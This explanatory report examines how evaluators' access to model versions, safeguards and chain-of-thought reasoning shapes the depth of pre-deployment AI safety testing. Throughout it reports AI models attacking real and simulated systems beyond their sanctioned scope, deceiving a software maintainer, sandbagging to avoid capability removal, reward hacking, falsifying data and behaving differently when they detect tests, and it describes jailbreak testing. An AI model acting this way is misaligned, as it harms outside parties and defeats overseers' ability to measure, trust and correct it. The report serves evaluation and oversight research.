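# How testers' access and expertise affect the depth of pre-deployment AI testing

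## What pre-deployment testing is and what makes it deep

Pre-deployment testing checks an AI model for dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies or weak safeguards before its developer releases it. The developer's staff, government institutes and outside evaluators all take part. Their results help the company decide whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

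One claim about pre-deployment testing is that a test's ability to find a danger depends more on who the testers were and what they could access (which versions of the model, which of its internal workings, and which company documents) than on how many days the test lasted. Many outsiders judge a test by its length, which is the figure they can see most easily. Evaluating the claim requires knowing how companies make models, what testers look for, and what it means for a test to be deep.

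### From pretraining to release

A company builds a model in stages. In pretraining, it runs an enormous amount of text through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts each next token (a word or part of one), and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, and it may have learned whatever the text contained about virology or computer intrusion.

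Post-training turns this into a usable product. Staff train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which software rewards answers that score well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report for its flagship model, says the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in ability increasingly to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more pretraining. Two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) can therefore differ a good deal in ability, even when they are the same size.

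Refusal training, which usually happens during post-training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests or to answer only the safe part of them. This changes how the model responds, but may not remove the underlying knowledge. A version without refusal training is called a helpful-only model. After training, the company adds classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Refusal training and classifiers together make up the safeguards.

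Companies release models gradually, and their own staff often use a model before anyone else does. OpenAI let its engineers use Astra widely as a coding agent only after the model had passed alignment tests and then spent a period in restricted use.

A person who types a question into the finished product tests all the layers at once. If no dangerous answer comes back, the model may lack the knowledge, refusal training may have led it to decline, or a classifier may have blocked the reply. The tester often cannot tell which from the output alone.

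### Who does the testing

Company teams test a model first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a two-stage routine in its report on third-party assessments. Staff measure whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as substantially helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If it does, they apply safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Missing a capability in the first stage is serious because staff don't go on to the second assessment if the model appears to fall below the threshold.

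Two government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building its testing team since November 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the name change, lists the institute's priorities as chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. Government bodies can also draw on national-security knowledge that private testers lack. However, AISI thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

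Three private evaluators, all nonprofit or research organisations, come up repeatedly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI agents can do on their own and how well companies control them. Apollo Research looks for strategic deception and sabotage. SecureBio tests biological capabilities. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio staff with backgrounds in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned an OpenAI model by hand.

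In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. NPR also found no law that compels companies to give evaluators access, so evaluators mostly have to negotiate what they may see. Access has begun to widen. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems.

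### What a test can find out

Testers may want to know what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold. The tests of Astra show how different these questions are and how easily one can make another harder to answer.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory knowledge that people mostly learn through hands-on work and that is relevant to creating a biological threat. Astra scored 63.33%, well below the expert mark of 80%. But it had declined to fully answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted all of those replies as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two. The raw score partly reflected refusal training, and a cautious estimate would put Astra above the expert mark.

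Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. UK AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as trying to insert harmful code into someone else's software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Every system involved was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

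Safeguard tests measure whether a determined user can get past a model's protections. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to defeat refusal training, while its production classifiers were off, so the result covers only one layer of protection. In one series, the attackers adapted to the model's replies, and OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it withstood every one of a given number of attempts. This strict standard is sensible because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a model has a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

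A model may do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, it may be capable of an attack and almost never start one unprompted, but have safeguards that anyone can bypass with a cleverly worded request. A clean result therefore applies only to the question the testers examined.

### Why a test can miss what is there

A capability test measures only what testers manage to bring out of the model. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. The AI Security Institute lists the usual methods: better prompts, better text-generation settings, fine-tuning (further training on relevant tasks), ways around the safeguards, and scaffolding (software, also called a harness, that gives the model tools and runs it in steps). The institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much as a well-motivated attacker would. OpenAI similarly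 calls its capability results for Astra a "lower bound". Testers who tune their methods on the same tasks they later score will instead overestimate the model, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

A test can understate a model's ability because the tester elicits it weakly or because the model sandbags, which means it deliberately underperforms. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with this awareness need not sandbag, but it may behave well in the test and differently in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

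### Depth as a probability

The depth of a test, d, is the probability that it reveals a danger, given that the danger exists. A test with a d of 0.9 would catch nine in ten models that have the danger. Missing the danger is a false negative, which has probability 1 − d.

What a decision-maker wants to know is slightly different: how likely is the danger now that the test has come back clean? That depends on d and also on p, the probability that the danger was there before anyone tested. If the test never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives:

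**chance of danger after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)**

The numerator is the share of cases in which the danger is real and the test misses it. The denominator is that share plus the share of cases in which there is no danger.

Suppose that p is 20%, so that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. A shallow test with a d of 0.3 catches 6 of the dangerous models and passes the other 14 along with the 80 harmless ones. Of the 94 models that pass, about 15% are dangerous, down from 20% before testing. A deep test with a d of 0.9 passes only 2 dangerous models out of 82, or about 2.4%, which is roughly an eighth of the starting figure. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured p or d for a real model in this way. The result is also sensitive to p. If p were 50%, about 41% of the models that passed the shallow test would be dangerous, compared with about 9% of those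 that passed the deep one.

The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety reasoning. By the formula, a clean result is some evidence of absence whenever d is above zero. The reasoning is flawed when d is low, because that evidence is then very weak.

Under this formula, two tests that each have a d of 0.3 and miss dangers for unrelated reasons would together miss 49% of dangers, compared with 70% for one test alone. If both tests fail for the same reason, for example because the model refuses every question in the field, the second test adds nothing, and asking more questions of the same sort does not help either.

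Assuming no false alarms is a simplification, because tests sometimes overstate what a model could do in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that benchmark results often exceed a system's practical usefulness because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. This matters little for a clean result. If one harmless model in ten set off a false alarm, the 2.4% above would become 2.7%.

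Apollo Research discounted its own reassuring result when it tested Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness that it was being tested. According to the account OpenAI published, Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and the short time available, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, which in this report's terms means Apollo judged its d to be low.

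### Breadth, duration and independence

A test's depth is assessed for one danger at a time, while its breadth is the number of dangers it covers. The AI Security Institute found a trade-off between the two. Automated question sets can cover many areas quickly but give low confidence about the limits of a model's ability. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, goes deeper into fewer areas and usually tries each scenario only once.

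Duration is the calendar time testers have with the model before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that more time makes tests more accurate because testers can design, debug and repeat their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) counters that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught failures that arose much earlier in development, such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It also argues that evaluators need the same access as employees.

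Independence is the tester's freedom from the company's influence. It affects whether findings reach the public unaltered and whether people should believe a clean report. This is separate from whether the test could have found the danger. A company's own team may have every tool it wants but also a strong interest in a clean result, while an outsider without that interest may only be able to send the model prompts. Independence is also hard to secure in so small a field. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but according to NPR, it has disclosed that needing access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have encountered the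 companies during their careers.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators commonly describe access by how far a tester can see into the model. Charnock and colleagues sort it as follows:

| Level | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read what the model writes |
| Grey-box | Use some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each token or some of its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text); fine-tune it on the tester's own data |
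| White-box | View and change all activations and gradients (numbers that show how a small change inside the model would affect its results); fine-tune it towards any goal the tester can define mathematically; examine the classifiers directly |

Black-box testers try prompts and examine the outputs. Charnock and colleagues point out that there are too many possible prompts to cover, so results depend heavily on the tester's elicitation methods. Deeper access allows methods that do not rely on finding the right prompt. It also gives a careless or dishonest tester more to leak, which is one reason companies withhold it.

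Charnock and colleagues define black-box access broadly. They include helpful-only models, raw chain of thought, checkpoints from earlier in training and the power to switch classifiers off, because none of these exposes the model's internals. A tester who can only send prompts to the launch version, with every refusal and filter in place, therefore gets the same label as one who reads the full reasoning of a model that refuses nothing. On a question about dangerous biology, those two tests would almost certainly differ in depth. When SecureBio examined two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had turned off the filter on biological content. Apollo Research could read Astra's chain of thought on two of its three days. Both arrangements still count as black-box access under this scheme, so the label alone is a poor guide to depth. SecureBio's published principles commit it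 to disclosing which configurations of a model it could use for each evaluation, and to saying publicly when it thinks its access was insufficient.

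## Helpful-only models and safeguards switched off

A black-box tester learns about a model only from its replies, so the results depend heavily on which version is tested. A company can provide the product as it will ship, the same model with its classifiers off, or a helpful-only model. The choice matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, because safeguards are meant to block those subjects.

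### Why a refusal reveals nothing about ability

Suppose a tester asks a model how to solve a practical problem in dangerous laboratory work, and the model declines. Refusal training teaches models to react to the subject and apparent purpose of a request. A model that knows the answer and a model that doesn't will therefore both decline, and about equally often. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a refusal on the tester's estimate:

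**odds that the model knows, after a refusal = odds before × (chance of refusing if it knows / chance of refusing if it doesn't)**

If a model has a 95% chance of refusing a biology question whether or not it knows the answer, the ratio of the two chances is 1, and a refusal doesn't change the odds that it knows. A tester who gets a thousand refusals to such questions learns a lot about the refusal training but nothing about the model's knowledge of biology.

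If the grader marks refusals as wrong, a model that refuses to answer gets the same low score as one that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI gave two scores for Astra's laboratory knowledge that differ by 16 of the 60 questions, and the result on those 16 depends entirely on how the grader treats a refusal.

A classifier that screens requests hides ability in the same way, because it blocks the question before the model can answer. If a classifier that screens answers blocks a reply, the reply looked dangerous, which is weak evidence that the model knew something, but the tester still can't check whether the reply was correct. Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards on a released product can obscure the limits of a model's capability, and that caps on the number of queries may leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics.

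### Three versions of one model

Each version of the model suits a different question:

| Version | What may hide the model's ability | Question the version can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Product as shipped | Classifiers and refusal training | How much dangerous help could a customer get on release day? |
| Same model, classifiers off | Refusal training | How does the model behave when no filter intervenes? |
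| Helpful-only model | Any refusals that remain | What could the model do for someone who got past every safeguard? |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company creates helpful-only models through post-training. These models matter because safeguards can fail after release. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against what it called the best defended systems. Someone who gets past the safeguards can use the model's underlying abilities, and testing a helpful-only model is the closest testers can get to observing those abilities directly.

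An imaginary test shows how far the results can diverge. It has 100 questions about practical problems in dangerous biological work, and the company has decided that a score of 70% calls for stronger safeguards. Let k be the share of questions the model is able to answer correctly, c the share that the classifiers block, and r the share that the model declines out of those that reach it. If the safeguards stop hard and easy questions alike, then:

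**score = k × (1 − r) × (1 − c)**

Suppose that k is 80% and that r and c are both 60%. The three tests then go as follows:

- On the product as shipped, the classifiers block 60 questions, the model declines 24 of the other 40, and it answers the last 16 with 80% accuracy. The score is about 13%.
- With the classifiers off, all 100 questions reach the model. It declines 60 and gets 32 of the other 40 right, for a score of 32%.
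- The helpful-only model answers everything and scores 80%.

Only the helpful-only test exceeds the 70% threshold. The 13% is a reasonable estimate of what a customer would get by asking directly, but it becomes a false negative if someone takes it as proof that the model lacks the knowledge. If staff run the first stage of the Frontier Model Forum's routine on a model that refuses, the refusals lower the score, and the staff may conclude that the model needs no safeguards.

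More testing days alone don't fix this. With 100 questions, the classifiers-off score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 4.7 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, this falls to about half a point, but the score is still around 32% when the true ability is 80%. Extra time helps if the tester spends it finding prompts that the model doesn't decline, which lowers r. The AI Security Institute counts breaking safeguards among its elicitation methods, but this work takes skill and could use up much of a short testing window. A helpful-only model makes most of this work unnecessary.

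A tester might instead ignore the refusals and score only the questions the model answered. With the classifiers off, this gives 32 out of 40, or 80%, which happens to be right. In a real test, this method would probably give the wrong score, because safeguards are more likely to block the most dangerous questions and leave the mildest ones to be scored.

Testers learn the most when they can compare all three versions. A tester with only the shipped product sees a single score and can't separate the model's underlying capability from the effects of refusal training and the classifiers. With all three versions, the tester can see that refusal training cut the score from 80% to 32% and that the classifiers cut it again to 13%. Charnock and colleagues say that helpful-only models and classifiers that can be switched off let evaluators estimate both the upper limit of a dangerous capability and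 the protection that the filters add.

### What testers ask for and what companies provide

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute described what outside evaluators need, based on its own experience. It asked for a helpful-only model alongside the version to be released, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune the model, which can also remove refusals. It wanted this access to find the full extent of a model's capabilities and to judge whether the existing protections were sufficient.

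In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies about outside testing before release. xAI said it had not commissioned any. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it had, and listed a model with its safety filters disabled as the highest level of access. It declined to name the testers and described the sharing as something it intended to do, which leaves some doubt about how much had taken place. OpenAI, answering about its o3 model, said its testers had received versions with filters, versions without them, and a "helpful-only" or base model. Neither Zhipu nor OpenAI reported giving anyone unrestricted fine-tuning or direct access to the model's internals.

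Zhipu reported giving at least one tester over three weeks of continuous access, with no limit on queries. OpenAI's longest access period was over two weeks, and its testers had limits, though higher ones than the public. For a test like the imaginary one above, OpenAI's arrangement would still probably allow deeper testing, because a helpful-only model removes refusals that would remain even with an extra week of queries.

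These are the companies' own accounts. The question asked for the highest level of access that any tester received, so other testers may have had much less. The form also put helpful-only models and base models in the same category. A base model, which has had no post-training, doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it may do poorly for reasons unrelated to refusals.

OpenAI said in November 2025 that organisations testing GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks had versions with and without safety mitigations. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, it also invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and rate how much it would help a novice. But OpenAI provides the version intended for the public by default, and gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it, so testers who want a helpful-only model have to persuade the company that they need one.

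Accounts of tests in 2026 mostly describe models with their filters turned off. SecureBio examined GPT-5.5 without its biological filter, and AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without their cyber classifiers. OpenAI itself runs many of the tests in Astra's system card without the safeguards that surround the model in production, because it wants the model's underlying behaviour to meet its standards. Turning off a filter leaves the refusal training in place, so these versions belong in the middle row of the table. If one of them completes a task, testers know it has the ability, but if it doesn't, they can't tell whether it lacked the ability or its refusal training stopped it.

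### The September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI used the middle version to test what Astra does unprompted (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The institute asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated the entire environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI then looked for attacks on targets outside the exercise, particularly supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on.

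Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed the attack.

The 29.2% and 6.3% rates compare two models, not Astra with and without its safeguards, so they don't measure how much the classifiers help. If the classifiers stopped 95% of these attacks, about 1.5% of runs would still end in one; if they stopped half, 14.6% would. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that doesn't show how often they succeed.

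AISI turned the classifiers off to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. If they had been on, AISI would have learned how often they worked, but they would have cut short the behaviour under study. A helpful-only model would also have suited this test badly, because AISI wanted to know what the released model tends to do, and training to decline harmful requests may help restrain that model.

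Two features of the test make it hard to apply the 29.2% rate to ordinary use. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A plain "no" might have lowered Astra's rate. The older models never asked for permission. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

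The rate also varies with the set-up. In the AISI exercises that Astra's system card covers, only about 12% of runs included any malicious action against an outside target. Completed attacks can't be more common than malicious actions in the same set of runs, so this figure and the completed-attack rate almost certainly come from different sets.

### Objections to testing a version that nobody can buy

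Companies can object that a model without safeguards is not the one they release, as OpenAI did after AISI's next large test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that both Astra models broke through the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled and warned that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model had gone on sale with stricter protections, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

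The objection is right that the result doesn't show what a customer can do today, but others need to know what the model can do without its safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also stressed that the models lacked the public version's barriers, but according to TRT Haber it still urged organisations to reassess their defences at once. For a company, the result shows how much it depends on its safeguards. A jailbreak is mostly an embarrassment if the helpful-only model can't do anything dangerous. If it can, the case for release rests on the safeguards, and testers need to attack the shipped version as well.

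OpenAI makes helpful-only models by training a model to answer, but this training may leave some refusals behind, which testers can count. If the helpful-only model in the imaginary test declined 5% of the questions, its score would fall from 80% to 76%, which is still above the threshold. Deliberately vague or incomplete answers are harder to spot, because they look like a lack of ability.

A difference in skill between the helpful-only model and the product is a more serious problem, because it can produce a false negative without any refusals. Post-training accounts for a growing share of recent gains in ability, so a helpful-only model built from an earlier checkpoint, or given less post-training, could be weaker than the product. Testers can also overestimate the product if safety training has reduced its skill. They could check for a difference by giving both models harmless questions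 similar to the dangerous ones in field and difficulty. If the scores match, a low helpful-only score on the dangerous questions is much more convincing. The AI Security Institute faced a similar problem when it considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would closely resemble the final model and be available earlier. It regarded how to define "sufficiently similar" as an unsolved problem.

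### When a test reaches real systems

Testing a model without safeguards also carries more risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack, and that leaked information about a classifier's weak points would help attackers. They think companies can manage these risks with the technical controls, contracts and vetting that other industries already use. In July 2026, however, the models under test caused the trouble themselves.

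That month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security attributes this to a misconfiguration that left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet. The evaluators had intended the exercise to stay inside that environment, so this was a containment failure regardless of what safeguards the models had.

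AISI had an incident of its own within days. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The institute had deliberately disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access, to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

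Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs. These shares are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would recur, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day in August.

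Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers had attacked real targets. AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved. It also found other causes, including some prompts that wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. OpenAI notes that the instructions named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. AISI did not run the same challenge with the classifiers on, so nobody knows how many of the 19 actions they would have stopped.

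AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Within an hour it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models. It then committed to tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

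AISI resumed testing models without their cyber safeguards, but under closer containment. It ran the September test of Astra entirely in simulation. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI kept internet access off for the December test. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to the simulated network than AISI had intended, which made the exercise easier than planned but put nobody outside at risk.

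Containment can make testing less thorough. AISI had originally allowed internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed, as a human attacker would. Without those tools, a model might fail at a task it could otherwise complete, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave better than it would elsewhere. Containment made little difference to the main finding in December, since both Astra models succeeded anyway. It would matter much more if a model failed, because the missing internet connection, like a refusal, might have hidden what the model could do.

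## Seeing the model's chain of thought

Using a helpful-only model avoids most refusals, but a tester who sees only its answers still has to guess why it failed a task. Seeing the chain of thought can reduce this guesswork, because a model that reasons before it answers often writes down what it tried and why it stopped.

Testers may see only the model's answer, a summary of its reasoning, or the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning text exactly as the model produced it. A second model usually writes the summary, which can be accurate and still leave out what a tester needs. If a model writes 20 pages about a task and one sentence about failing it on purpose, a reasonable summary might omit that sentence.

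There is little evidence on how much testers lose by seeing a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text. PulseAugur's *AI monitorability research shows reasoning traces boost detection of surreptitious behavior*, a machine-written digest of early METR work, reports that detailed reasoning helped a monitor (a second model that checks for misbehaviour) more with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It suggests summarisation as one reason, but the two models differ in many other ways.

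OpenAI decides which testers may read its models' hidden reasoning. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had given several organisations direct access to GPT-5's reasoning so they could identify sandbagging or scheming that might not be visible elsewhere. Scheming means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others.

Two testers of the same model can get different access. METR (2026) had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, but Apollo Research did not, which limited what Apollo could say about Astra a few months later. At one high reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples. Apollo had no such figure for Sol, so OpenAI compares Astra with the older GPT-5.5, at 27.7%. Apollo was comparing how often Sol and Astra falsified data, but it couldn't check whether awareness of being tested had risen between the two models.

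### One failed task, four explanations

Suppose a tester asks a model to retrieve a file from a protected server on a simulated network, and the model eventually reports that it could not get in. At least four causes would produce the same report:

| Cause | What the raw reasoning might contain | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Serious attempts that rest on a misunderstanding of the server's software | Count a failure, perhaps after trying better tools |
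| Refusal | A decision that the request is harmful, then a plan to give a vague excuse | Repeat the task with a helpful-only model |
| Broken test | A note that the server doesn't respond even to harmless commands | Repair the environment and run the task again |
| Sandbagging | Speculation that a high score will lead to restrictions, then a choice to stop short | Treat the score as too low and investigate why |

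If the model succeeds at 60 of 100 such tasks, its true ability could be anywhere from 60% to 100% based on the answers alone, because any of the failures might have a cause other than inability. If the reasoning shows that the model genuinely tried and failed at 25 of the other 40, the range narrows to 60–75%, at least for the tools and prompts the tester used.

A tester can often identify a refusal or a broken server without seeing the chain of thought, but sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to identify. OpenAI concedes in Astra's system card that someone who sees only a model's actions would struggle to tell it from a lack of ability. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests to avoid having capabilities removed.

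### How METR used GPT-5's reasoning

In 2025, METR assessed whether GPT-5, or models somewhat beyond it, could drastically speed up AI research or sustain themselves outside human control, and concluded that neither was likely. Modest test scores support that conclusion only if the model was trying to do well. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. Without access to that reasoning, METR would have had to rely only on its test scores and the assurances OpenAI gave about matters such as the pressures the model had faced in training.

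The same review detected many cases of cheating. In related work, METR used chains of thought to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. METR found that the models cheated despite being aware that this went against the user's intentions. The models' actions alone would have revealed the shortcut, but not whether the models had misunderstood the rules.

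How testers classify runs in which a model cheats can greatly change a result. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes in half of its attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. It considered neither figure a robust measurement.

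METR took the same approach to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and published more detail about its checks. It reviewed failed runs by hand and found that some tasks were broken. Excluding seven problematic tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, but this did not change METR's conclusions about risk.

METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 51 transcripts with visible reasoning for sandbagging. The monitor flagged seven, which people read and found to be false alarms. Staff also read 30 other transcripts and found no sign of sandbagging. In earlier work, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If it does as well on real ones, and the 51 transcripts are a fair sample, it would very probably have caught at least one case had the model been sandbagging in more than about 7% of runs. Rarer sandbagging would barely affect an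 average score. This is fairly good evidence against routine sandbagging, provided that a sandbagging model writes down what it is doing. METR was more cautious, calling the sample very limited and drawing no confident conclusions.

Readers of testing reports see less of the model's reasoning than the testers do. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted some longer extracts of reasoning from its GPT-5 report, but said no redaction affected the conclusions.

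### Editing o3's reasoning

A tester who reads the chain of thought can see that a model suspects it is being tested, but not whether the suspicion changes its behaviour. In Apollo's tests of GPT-5, the model reasoned in 48% of samples about how its work would be graded, and in about 14% it recognised that its alignment was being tested. It took fewer deceptive actions in the samples where it recognised an alignment test, and Apollo first took this as a sign that noticing the test made GPT-5 behave better. Apollo withdrew that claim after repeating the analysis with improved graders, because differences between the test environments explained the pattern.

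Combining results from different environments can make a model seem less deceptive when it suspects a test, even if suspicion has no effect. Suppose a model deceives in 1% of runs in an obviously artificial environment and in 10% of runs in a realistic one, whether or not it suspects a test. It voices suspicion in 300 of 1,000 artificial runs and 20 of 1,000 realistic ones. In the combined results, it deceives in about 1.6% of the runs where it voices suspicion and about 6.3% of the others.

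Changing the reasoning and watching what follows is a better test. Apollo and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3 model in a study published in September 2025. They counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the two halves of the experiment, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the results:

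- **Removal.** The researchers started with reasoning in which o3 had mentioned being evaluated and took those passages out. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.
- **Insertion.** They started with reasoning that made no mention of an evaluation and added such a passage from another transcript. The rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Removing the passages where o3 mentioned a test raised its rate of bad behavior to almost the same level as in runs where it had never mentioned one. Inserting such passages lowered the rate, but closed only about half of the gap between the two starting rates. If any disturbance to the text made o3 behave worse, insertion should have raised the rate too. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, says nobody fully knows why awareness has only a partial effect. He suggests that the model may weigh several considerations at once, or that deleting the visible passages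 leaves some underlying awareness in place.

The experiment requires permission to edit the model's reasoning as well as read it. The researchers can stop the model, alter what it has written, and let it continue as though the altered reasoning were its own. The edit affects what follows because each token a language model produces depends on all the text before it. Pasting the altered reasoning into a prompt is a poor substitute, because the model would treat it as the user's writing. Apollo notes that standard black-box access does not allow this kind of editing. For the o3 study, OpenAI gave Apollo rate-limited access to the internal reasoning, did most of the model training, and provided the required infrastructure.

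In the same study, o3's covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% after it was trained not to scheme. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that o3 might have improved partly because it recognized the tests, since the share of samples in which it explicitly wrote that it was being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. That rise would account for only about 2 of the 12.6 percentage points, even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all the additional samples. If awareness played a larger part, o3 mostly did not write it down.

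### When the reasoning leaves something out

The main objection to chain-of-thought evidence is that the text may omit whatever drives the answer, because a model computes a great deal that it never puts into words. Anthropic has found signs of evaluation awareness in a model's activations when its reasoning mentioned none. Long transcripts are also hard to interpret. Apollo found that some went on for many pages without a clear conclusion, and that the models sometimes used words in odd ways. METR found the phrase "code illusions" in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning.

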